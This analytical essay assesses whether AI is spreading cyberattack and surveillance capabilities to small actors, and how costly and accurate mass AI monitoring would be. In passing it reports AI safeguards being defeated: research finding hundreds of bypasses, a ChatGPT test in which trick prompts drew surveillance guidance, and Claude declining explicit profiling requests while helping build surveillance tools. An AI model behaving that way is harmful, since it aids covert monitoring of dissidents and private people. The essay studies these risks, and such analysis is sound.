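All six estimates are consistent with a gap of roughly three months to a little over six, but they don't show that the gap is steadily closing. AISI's old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two open-weight models. Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly. The estimates also depend on when they were made, because the gap is usually smallest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one.

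The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than well-guarded real networks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Price also affects how many people can use a capability. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a closed model with similar scores on the short tasks, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for about 3,600 tasks with DeepSeek's model and 80 with the closed one. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for its closed equivalent.

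Anyone can download these models, but few people own computers that can run the largest ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, and most small actors would also have to rent, which would give a cloud company some chance of noticing them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best closed models within a year. It may therefore take longer than the table suggests before someone can use a given capability in complete privacy.

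### Whether the models refuse

A model that can help with an attack may still refuse. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

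CAISI's results are less stark. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software without stating such a purpose. A safeguard like this mainly stops attackers who state their intent. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models.

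Refusals in open-weight models are only a temporary obstacle, because people who run a model on their own hardware can remove them. The safeguards of closed models can also be defeated. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of ways to do so in models from xAI and Google. But the developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard for every user at once.

The same freedom can help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos doubts that such benefits offset the risk, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as criminal gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

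### What a preparation window allows

The *preparation window* is the time between when a capability appears in restricted models and when it appears in open-weight ones. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing use that time to fix software, but the window helps only the organisations that install the fixes before it ends.

A few months more or less can make a large difference. Suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes one month. In a well-run industry, half of the organisations still exposed then install the fix each month. In a badly run one, it takes three months for half of them to do so. With these invented rates, the share still exposed when the window closes would be:

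| Length of window | Well-run industry | Badly run industry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 7 months | 1.6 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 months | 0.2 per cent | 12.5 per cent |

The badly run industry with ten months to make repairs ends up no safer than the well-run one with four. Faster repairs can therefore make up for having less time, and they don't depend on what a Chinese developer decides to release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

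Some developers of open-weight models have begun to create short windows themselves by delaying the release of weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then published the weights. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is too short to protect most of the people the model could harm. Even in the well-run industry above, with a fix ready on the first day, only about 29 per cent of organisations would have installed it in that time.

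Security fixes can also help attackers. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks from fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The danger from such a flaw starts when its fix becomes public, no matter how far behind open-weight models are. Developers can reduce this danger by delivering each fix as soon as they publish it.

Predicting the length of the next window from the last one is risky. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would have produced an open-weight equivalent between August and November. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was well short of Mythos Preview, scoring 21 per cent on a test of developing software attacks compared with 57 per cent.

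AISI also warns against applying its estimate to other abilities, and defenses against biological misuse would probably need a longer window. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 takes full effect 11 months after its announcement. If a dangerous biological capability reached open-weight models as quickly as general ability seems to, it would arrive before the policy took full effect.

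### The attacks of autumn 2026

Incident reports show whether attackers are using the capabilities that tests find in models. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented number of cyber incidents. He pointed to how quickly developers were finding and repairing flaws, including more than a thousand in one month in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

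Three weeks later the UK cyber agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated tools built for legitimate security testing, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

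The two statements are compatible because the autumn attacks relied on well-known weaknesses. The NCSC said in its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools search more thoroughly than a person, learn from failures at once and cost little to run.

Familiar kinds of attack can do much more damage when they take much less effort. Suppose one organisation in 500 has left a password where an outsider could find it. An attacker who can check 50 organisations a month would expect to find one such password every ten months. With a tool that checks 5,000 a month, the same attacker would expect to find ten every month without gaining any new skill.

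On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

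The warnings are good evidence that attackers have adopted AI, but poor evidence of how much harm it has added. The "marked rise" is not quantified, and part of it may come from investigators getting better at recognising the tools. The NCSC says the tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future versions may not be. The reports also don't separate small actors from large ones. According to Martin's November account, the FBI has found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the most prominent tool.

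That tool also shows how hard it is to reverse the spread of a capability. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting the tool on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 of the tool's control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but the removal clearly did not stop people from obtaining the tool.

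### How much of the sceptical case survives

The autumn reports support some of the reasons sceptics have long given for doubting that AI would transform computer attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but expects it to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

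Narayanan and Kapoor argued from the history of fuzzers that automated tools have usually helped defenders more, and that may still be true in the long run. But Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has warned that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails, but a hospital can't let an unreliable one rearrange its network.

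AI now appears able to sustain a long attack without expert help. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step network. By 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest network AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet. It titled its own post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

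A simulated network is still easier to attack than a real one with alert defenders. But organisations can no longer safely base their plans on 2025 evidence of what AI could not do, especially if they need a year to replace their equipment.

### Which harms have spread

Small actors now have cheap help with break-ins, but the evidence does not extend to every harm that people fear from them:

| Harm or ability | Has AI spread it to small actors? |
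|---|---|
| Breaking into poorly defended systems | Yes, although states use the same tools |
| Attacking well-defended software through new flaws | Partly, with open-weight models some months behind the best closed ones |
| Causing long failures of power or water supplies | Not shown, although attackers are targeting critical sectors |
| Answering difficult biology questions | Yes, in tests at a desk |
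| Completing the laboratory work to make a virus | Not shown, and mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most |
| Causing a pandemic | Not shown |

The first step of the four-step argument is therefore well supported for computer crime but much less well supported for mass killing. Ordinary security measures would have stopped most of the attacks seen so far, which is a reason to spread those measures more widely. Bostrom's case for watching everyone depends on the existence of a weapon that a few people could use to devastate civilisation. Neither the biology studies nor the autumn attacks show that AI has made such a weapon available.

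They also don't show that it won't. Nobody can ethically test whether beginners could cause a pandemic, so researchers use harmless substitutes like the virus in Active Site's trial. A larger trial of that kind with current models would be especially useful. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, it would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

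## How concentrated the capacity to monitor is

The argument's second step is that a few states and firms hold the means of monitoring small actors. Monitoring takes data, computing power, legal access and enforcement staff, and these are not equally concentrated. Almost anyone can now afford to have AI analyse text, and much personal data is for sale. But hardly anyone except a state can force a phone company to hand over its records or send officers to someone's door.

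### Data

Most personal data starts out with private companies. A mobile operator knows roughly where each phone is, an email provider stores messages, and an app may record its user's location every few minutes. States hold tax files, criminal records and identity registers. Cameras have many owners. The United States had about 70 million cameras in 2018, or roughly one for every five people, according to a court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*.

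People who want data they don't already hold can get it in four ways:

| Method | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Compel | An order to an email provider | States |
| Buy | Location records from apps and advertising | States and private customers |
| Steal or trick | A false request to a mobile network | States, contractors and criminals |
| Collect what is public | Social media posts | Anyone |

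*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a system that monitors hundreds of millions of people with location data bought from consumer apps and digital advertising. The records often carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another is usually easy to match to its owner.

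Mobile operators don't fully control their customers' location data either. Phone networks have to answer one another's requests so that people can use their phones abroad. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes two covert surveillance groups that posed as operators to exploit this. One campaign also sent a text message with hidden commands that made the SIM card reveal the phone's location.

Criminals steal data in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described accounts the company had banned over the previous months. Some belonged to criminals who had broken into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One French-speaking criminal had combined several stolen datasets into a searchable service, a small private version of a police database.

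*The Upstream Blind Spot* argues that debates about AI surveillance focus on how data is analysed and neglect how it is extracted. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Extraction does matter, because a model can analyse only what somebody has collected. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to governments, so the best tools for taking private messages are still harder to get than the tools for analysing them.

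AI is making usable data more common by turning recordings into searchable text, but encryption is making it less common. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October, the company could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Location and contact records may therefore become easier to get, while the content of private messages becomes harder to get.

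### The cost of reading everything

Collecting data used to be easier than analysing it. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that a director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to "collect it all" when the agency could not yet analyse that much data. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, argues that language models have removed that limit on analysis.

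A calculation shows how cheap analysis has become. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, produced 5,000 tokens of messages a day, the total would be

5,000 × 330 million × 365 ≈ 600 trillion tokens a year.

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $60 million. The other rows below use December 2026 list prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The video figures are based on an assumed camera on each person for 16 waking hours a day and 258 tokens per image, the rate Google gives for its live service.

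| Material and model | Price per million tokens | Cost per year | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, illustrative price | $0.10 | $60 million | $0.18 |
| Text, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, when results can wait | $0.125 | $75 million | $0.23 |
| Text, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $151 million | $0.46 |
| Text, Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $2.4 billion | $7.30 |
| One image a minute, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $7.5 billion | $23 |
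| One image a second, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $447 billion | $1,360 |

These prices cover only reading. Having Flash-Lite also write a 100-token note on every person every day would add about $18 million a year. The more expensive model costs 16 times as much per token, but a government could use it only on messages the cheaper one flagged. If one message in a thousand were flagged, the second reading would cost about $2.4 million.

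The United States spends more than $70 billion a year on its national intelligence programme, and $151 million is about 0.2 per cent of that. Text analysis is no longer the main constraint on monitoring by a large state. Reading the same amount of text per person for a town of 30,000 would cost under $14,000 a year, which a local employer or landlord could pay, though they would find it much harder to get hold of the messages.

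Analysing video with a language model is still expensive. At one image a second, it takes nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as the text and costs almost ten times the $140 per person that Bostrom assumed for his whole Panopticon. A rich country could afford one image a minute, but that would miss most of what people do. Narrower tasks cost less than this estimate. A number-plate reader uses simple software to reduce each picture to a few characters, so searching for one car across a city doesn't require a language model to process every frame.

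The volume of work also affects who could do it. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The text in the example would have added about 4 per cent to that, and one image a second would have come to more than 100 times Google's total. Only a few firms and states have computers on anything like this scale. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI systems it tracked was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, and that companies owned most of it. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers, but the ranking is probably right. The capacity to analyse a nation's video is therefore highly concentrated, much more so than the capacity to analyse its text.

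### Surveillance systems built with Claude

Anthropic's September report gives an unusually detailed account of states using AI for surveillance. Its cases show which parts of a surveillance system AI can supply, but not how common the practice is, because the company can see only what people do with its own model, Claude.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognises speakers who change SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and infers who may have met in secret. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the dossier tool's check for a court order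 removed.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but it could not switch off the platform because the platform runs local models on local computers. Mali, one of the world's poorer countries, did not need a large technology firm's cooperation to run the system. A platform like this also does not have to read everything. At Flash-Lite's price, a model could read 100,000 tokens about one person for 2.5 cents.

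Anthropic found accounts in China that it linked to an intelligence operation on religious affairs. Their users produced files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. The files followed templates with a space for each person's scandals and other "grab handles", material that officials could use as leverage. According to Anthropic, an operation that once employed many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office producing thousands of investigations a month.

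The evidence for that reduction is limited. Anthropic's case study describes one operator running four streams of work at once, but gives no earlier staff numbers and doesn't assess the quality of the investigations. A large saving in staff is still plausible, because the work involved translating, summarising and filling in forms, which language models do well.

In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies ran 16 accounts between them. One used Claude to build a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but harvested users' identities from social networks. The other analysed 155,216 posts on X and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Both units fed data into a central system called Arman, which kept files on people's national identity numbers, beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts.

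| Case | What AI made easier to get | What still came from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Software engineering, and the writing of dossiers | Access to the mobile networks and civil registers, and officers to act |
| China | Translation, research and report writing | The choice of targets, and the power to use the leverage |
| Iran | The browser extension, and analysis of posts | Identity and criminal records, the central case files, and officers to act |

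The Iranian extension needed no legal access, so a criminal could have built and spread something similar. The Malian platform would be almost useless to a private person, because it would have nothing to analyse without a connection to the mobile networks.

Anthropic's safeguards worked only some of the time. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but often helped them build tools to do it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. He also said that some users moved to open models once Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. All the surveillance cases involved models less capable than Anthropic's best, so withholding only the strongest models would not have prevented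 them.

### Surveillance by private people

Private groups and individuals can use the same tools. Anthropic also found a network that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The network was doing to Iranians much of what the Iranian state's own units were doing. It had collected posts from more than 500 social media channels, profiled people inside Iran, and sorted them by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. It also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people.

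An ordinary chatbot will often explain how to set up surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) reports a test of the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The 110 requests covered seven kinds of task, including locating a person, writing face-recognition code and planning a hidden network of microphones in a flat. Half used plain language, and half used tricks meant to get around the safeguards.

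ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 trick ones. Some replies stated a refusal but then supplied instructions or working code. The requests were not a representative sample, so these results don't show how often ChatGPT helps in general. The study also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare ChatGPT's help with what the same person could have found through a search engine. It is good evidence that the safeguards would not stop a determined person, but weaker evidence that the advice would make that person more capable.

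*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, tested the unmasking of anonymous users more directly. The researchers gave language models people's comments from the discussion site Reddit. The best model guessed personal details, such as where the writer lived, with up to 85 per cent accuracy on the first try. Writers can reveal such details without stating them, for example by mentioning a local road junction or a school holiday.

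Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went from guessing details to finding the person in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their method takes three steps:

1. A model reads an anonymous person's posts and lists clues to their identity, such as a job, a hobby or a town.
2. A search compares those clues with a large set of other profiles and returns the closest ones.
3. A model examines the closest profiles and either names a match or declines to.

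In the best result, the method found 68 per cent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it named were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The researchers had to test the method on people whose identities they could check, and these people may have been easier to find than someone careful to hide. But the experiment suggests that a pseudonym now gives only weak protection to people who post freely under it. Reading a million tokens of a person's posts, about 750,000 words, costs between 25 cents and $4 at Google's prices.

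Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, proposes that AI developers track mass de-anonymisation as a risk, as they do help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is sensible, but it would cover only the developers that chose to do it, and the reading and matching needed to identify people don't require a frontier model.

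### Legal access in the United States

Legal access has spread much less than analysis, though American law makes an important exception for data that is for sale.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the US government's main power to compel data about foreigners. It lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. An estimated 349,823 people or groups were targeted in 2025. Because so much of the world uses American email and cloud services, the law gives the US government a reach that few other governments have.

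Section 702 has been repealed, but the surveillance continues. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the repeal took effect automatically on 12 June 2026 and that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. It last did so on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, so collection can continue until March 2027.

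Companies can't easily refuse in the meantime, because they risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Yahoo refused an order during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ruled that the order was still valid. A state with authority over a technology company can usually get the data the company holds, unless the company has used encryption that it can't undo.

If Congress does nothing by March, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. If each application took ten hours of legal work, covering all the 2025 targets would occupy about 2,000 lawyers for a year. In practice, agencies would drop many targets and watch others by different means, including collection abroad that the act doesn't govern.

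The stricter test would be especially hard to meet when the target is a small actor, because someone planning an attack alone may have no link to any foreign group. A "lone wolf" provision used to cover some of these people, but it expired in 2020. Section 702 was never meant for targeting Americans at home.

It does bring in Americans' messages when they write to a foreign target, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The overall fall suggests that an agency can hold a great deal of data and still search it much less often. But the FBI approves its own searches, so outsiders have to trust it to keep the number down.

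Congress is divided over whether to require a warrant under Section 702. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds wants to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a version passed next year to be "very different". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. More than 25 civil society groups want any renewal to be properly debated and to require a warrant.

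Those groups also want Congress to close the "data broker loophole". Under *Carpenter*, police generally need a warrant for phone-location history, but federal agencies have taken the view that they may buy similar records without one, as any other customer can. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not, and the loophole was still open in early December 2026. A separate law from 2024 bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not to American agencies.

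Buying surveillance capabilities extends the state's reach and also increases the number of organisations that can monitor people. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Sam Biddle says that capabilities once associated with the NSA or CIA are now for sale, and that the user can be "a contractor in Virginia". His fellow panellist Jason Koebler calls this a way to sidestep warrants. Both descriptions fit Webloc, because a company that combines location records for hundreds of millions of people has a capacity that only a few intelligence agencies had 20 years ago. Although such a company can't compel anyone to hand over data, it may not need that power to monitor people.

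### Legal access in China and the European Union

Chinese law gives the state broader access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data. Those agencies must follow approval procedures, but no independent court can refuse them as an American judge can refuse a warrant. Mobile customers must also register under their real names, which makes it much easier to link a phone to its owner.

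China's 2021 privacy law also restricts what companies may do with personal information. It requires a lawful basis for collecting the data and sets penalties for misuse. The law formally applies to state bodies too, but with wide exceptions. If officials enforce it mainly against companies, private access to data will shrink while the state's access stays broad, so legal access will become more concentrated than in the United States.

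The European Union puts more limits on both. Its data protection law makes it harder for brokers to collect and resell personal information. Since 2014 the EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against laws that made phone companies keep everyone's records in case the police wanted them. The court allows such retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security, provided a court or independent body can review the decision. The AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

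However, national security is still mainly each member state's responsibility, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for that purpose. European law therefore restrains companies and ordinary police work more reliably than it restrains intelligence agencies. A warning about a catastrophic attack would probably fall within this exception, where citizens would find it hardest to check what their government was doing.

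### People to act on the results

Enforcement staff are the most concentrated input, because most states reserve arrest and forced entry for their own officers. Private people can do harm with what they learn, for example by publishing a home address or blackmailing someone. They can also report a suspected attacker to the police, but they have few lawful ways to stop that person themselves.

Anthropic's cases show how much depends on this last input. The operation that tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where many Uyghurs come from. That information is leverage only for someone who can have the relatives threatened or detained, which requires help from security forces in China. In another case, Claude helped a police academy student name ten Chinese citizens for what the authorities call "control", which can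 include coercive questioning and close monitoring. A foreign company with the same list could have done much less to those ten people.

Software can enforce a rule with hardly any staff wherever people depend on a service that someone else controls. Private companies can do this too: a bank can freeze an account automatically, and an airline can cancel a ticket. Software is less useful against an attacker who is already in a laboratory with everything they need, because somebody has to go there to stop them.

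AI can also make police officers scarcer relative to their workload. If an office with one or two employees produces 3,000 investigations a month, and one in ten requires two officers to spend two days on a visit, the police need 1,200 officer-days a month, or about 60 full-time officers. If better software doubled the number of investigations, the police would need about 60 more officers or would have to ignore half of the cases that required a visit.

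## Whether central monitoring can catch small attackers

More alerts help the police only if enough of them lead to real attackers. This is hard when attackers are very rare, because monitoring a whole population with even a small error rate flags a large number of innocent people.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Imagine a country of 300 million people, 300 of whom are plotting an attack. That is one person in a million, close to the share Bostrom finds plausible. Suppose a monitoring system detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 297 plotters, but it also flags about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,010 for each plotter. The general rule is

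innocent people per plotter found ≈ false-alarm rate ÷ (detection rate × plotters' share of the population)

Bostrom thinks there would probably be strong public support for jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter if an easily made weapon had already ruined a few great cities. The monitoring system's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent to reach that ratio.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
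|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3,000,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 300,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 per cent | 30,000 | 101 |
| 0.001 per cent | 3,000 | 10 |

Monitoring has to be more accurate when plotters are rarer. If the country had only 30 plotters, the system would need the rate in the last row just to get down to 100 innocent people flagged for each plotter.

These figures also assume that the system judges each person once, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would judge people continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of the population every day, it would flag about 31 per cent of people at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as chemistry teachers and gun collectors, so fewer people would come under suspicion but each would suffer more from it.

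Whether 300,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the police do about them. If two officers spent two days on each case, the work would occupy about 5,000 officers for a year, which a large country could manage. But a plotter may be able to seem harmless for two days. If following one suspect around the clock for a month took 20 officers, following all 300,000 would take 500,000 officers for a year.

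Bostrom mentions two alternatives to prison that would do less harm to innocent people. A government could bar people it suspects on weak evidence from getting the equipment and materials needed for an attack, or it could make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear his surveillance tags. At his assumed price of $140 a year, tagging 300,000 people would cost $42 million, compared with $42 billion for the whole country. Neither measure would hinder a plotter whom the system had never flagged.

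In this example, the system misses three of the 300 plotters. Stopping the other 297 would probably save the country if each plotter could destroy one city, but missing three would be a disaster if one release of a pathogen could kill billions. If the system has a 99 per cent chance of catching each plotter, independently of the others, its chance of catching all 300 is only about 5 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a detection rate of about 99.965 per cent. Mass monitoring is therefore least reliable against self-spreading weapons, where Bostrom's argument from numbers is strongest.

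The detection rate would also be difficult to know before relying on the system. Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the system on ordinary people, but they have few real plotters to test it on. A system that recognised all of 20 past attackers might still have a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, and future attackers would try to behave differently. Behaviour predicts individual violence poorly, since anger, isolation and an interest in weapons are all common among people who never hurt anyone.

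### A second look by AI

AI makes it cheap to check the first list more carefully. A model could read 100,000 tokens about each of the 300,000 flagged people for about $120,000, at the $4 per million tokens that Google charges for its more expensive model. If the model kept 99 per cent of the plotters on the list and cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people, about 294 plotters and 3,000 innocent people would remain, or about ten innocent people per plotter.

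This is the best reason to think that AI could make central monitoring workable. No police force could have given 300,000 files a careful reading before. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the first system's mistakes. Suppose instead that some of the innocent people look guilty to both:

| Share of innocent suspects who fool both systems | Innocent people left on the list | Innocent people per plotter found |
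|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 6,000 | 20 |
| 10 per cent | 33,000 | 111 |
| 50 per cent | 152,000 | 515 |

If both systems wrongly flag the same 10 per cent of innocent suspects, the list again contains more than 100 innocent people per plotter, however carefully the reviewer treats everyone else.

Two monitoring systems are likely to make the same mistakes when they read the same material. For example, a novelist might spend a month asking how poisons work. The first system flags her messages, and a better model also flags them because nothing in them mentions the novel. A third and fourth model would probably do the same. A phone call to her publisher would correct the mistake by confirming that she is writing a novel.

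Adding reviewers also can't catch the three plotters the first system missed, because their files never reach a reviewer. A government could set the first system to flag more people and rely on the reviewer to clear the innocent ones. That would catch more plotters if their preparations had left traces, but the reviewer would also read many more innocent people's messages.

### Which preparations leave a trace

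Bostrom says that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how easy the preparations are to observe, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do.

A monitor is more likely to catch a project that takes longer. Suppose the police have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a project in any month. They would have a 74 per cent chance of noticing a six-month project, but only a 20 per cent chance of noticing a one-month project. A biological weapon might take a long time to make, but an attack on a computer network can be over in an afternoon, before anyone has read the alert.

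Preparations also leave their traces in different places:

| Preparation | Possible trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing the plan | Call records and messages, unless encryption hides the content | Phone and internet companies, and the other people involved |
| Asking a hosted AI model for help | The conversation and account details | The AI company |
| Asking a model on one's own computer | Files on that computer, if the user keeps them | The user |
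| Ordering specialised materials | Orders, payments and deliveries | Suppliers, banks and couriers |
| Buying ordinary materials | Receipts much like everyone else's | Shops and banks |
| Working in a private room | Noise, smells or odd hours | Housemates and neighbours |

A state with broad legal access can compel most of these companies to hand over their records. This doesn't help if the company has no record, and it helps little if the record is a receipt for ordinary goods, because the state can't tell an attacker's receipt from a farmer's or a decorator's.

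Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't need an internet connection to use it. No provider receives the conversation, so investigators can't obtain it through a court order, a data purchase or a tapped cable.

The website that supplied the model may have a record of the download, but this is very weak evidence. If a million people downloaded the same model and ten of them were plotters, the list would contain about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter. The police might find the conversation by seizing the computer, but they would first need another reason to suspect its owner.

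To detect attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, a government would have to put monitoring software on every private computer or a camera in front of every screen. Bostrom's tag would provide the camera. The spread of open-weight models therefore makes moderate central monitoring less useful and leaves a determined government with options that are more intrusive. For now, attackers have to rent computers to run the largest models, which narrows the gap in monitoring a little.

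### Attackers in another country

Even a perfect domestic surveillance system would cover only the people living under it. A hacker abroad can attack a hospital without visiting the hospital's country, buying anything there or speaking to anyone in it. Monitoring that country's residents would reveal nothing about the hacker until the attack reached the hospital's network.

Foreign intelligence can detect some attacks from abroad. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, describes one case in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The FBI used Section 702, a foreign intelligence law, to identify Chinese efforts to hack a transport hub in the United States. It warned the operators so that they could limit the damage, but the hackers themselves were outside its jurisdiction.

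Surveillance under Section 702 can also miss attackers. Agencies may not use it to collect a conversation between two people in Ohio, and American companies have nothing to hand over on an overseas hacker who uses a private computer and no American email or cloud service.

An international system might close these gaps if every state monitored its own population and shared the results, but a state that shelters hackers has little reason to join.

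### What earlier programmes contributed

Two large American surveillance programmes offer some evidence of what monitoring achieves. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which could read classified files on both programmes, reviewed them in 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed them.

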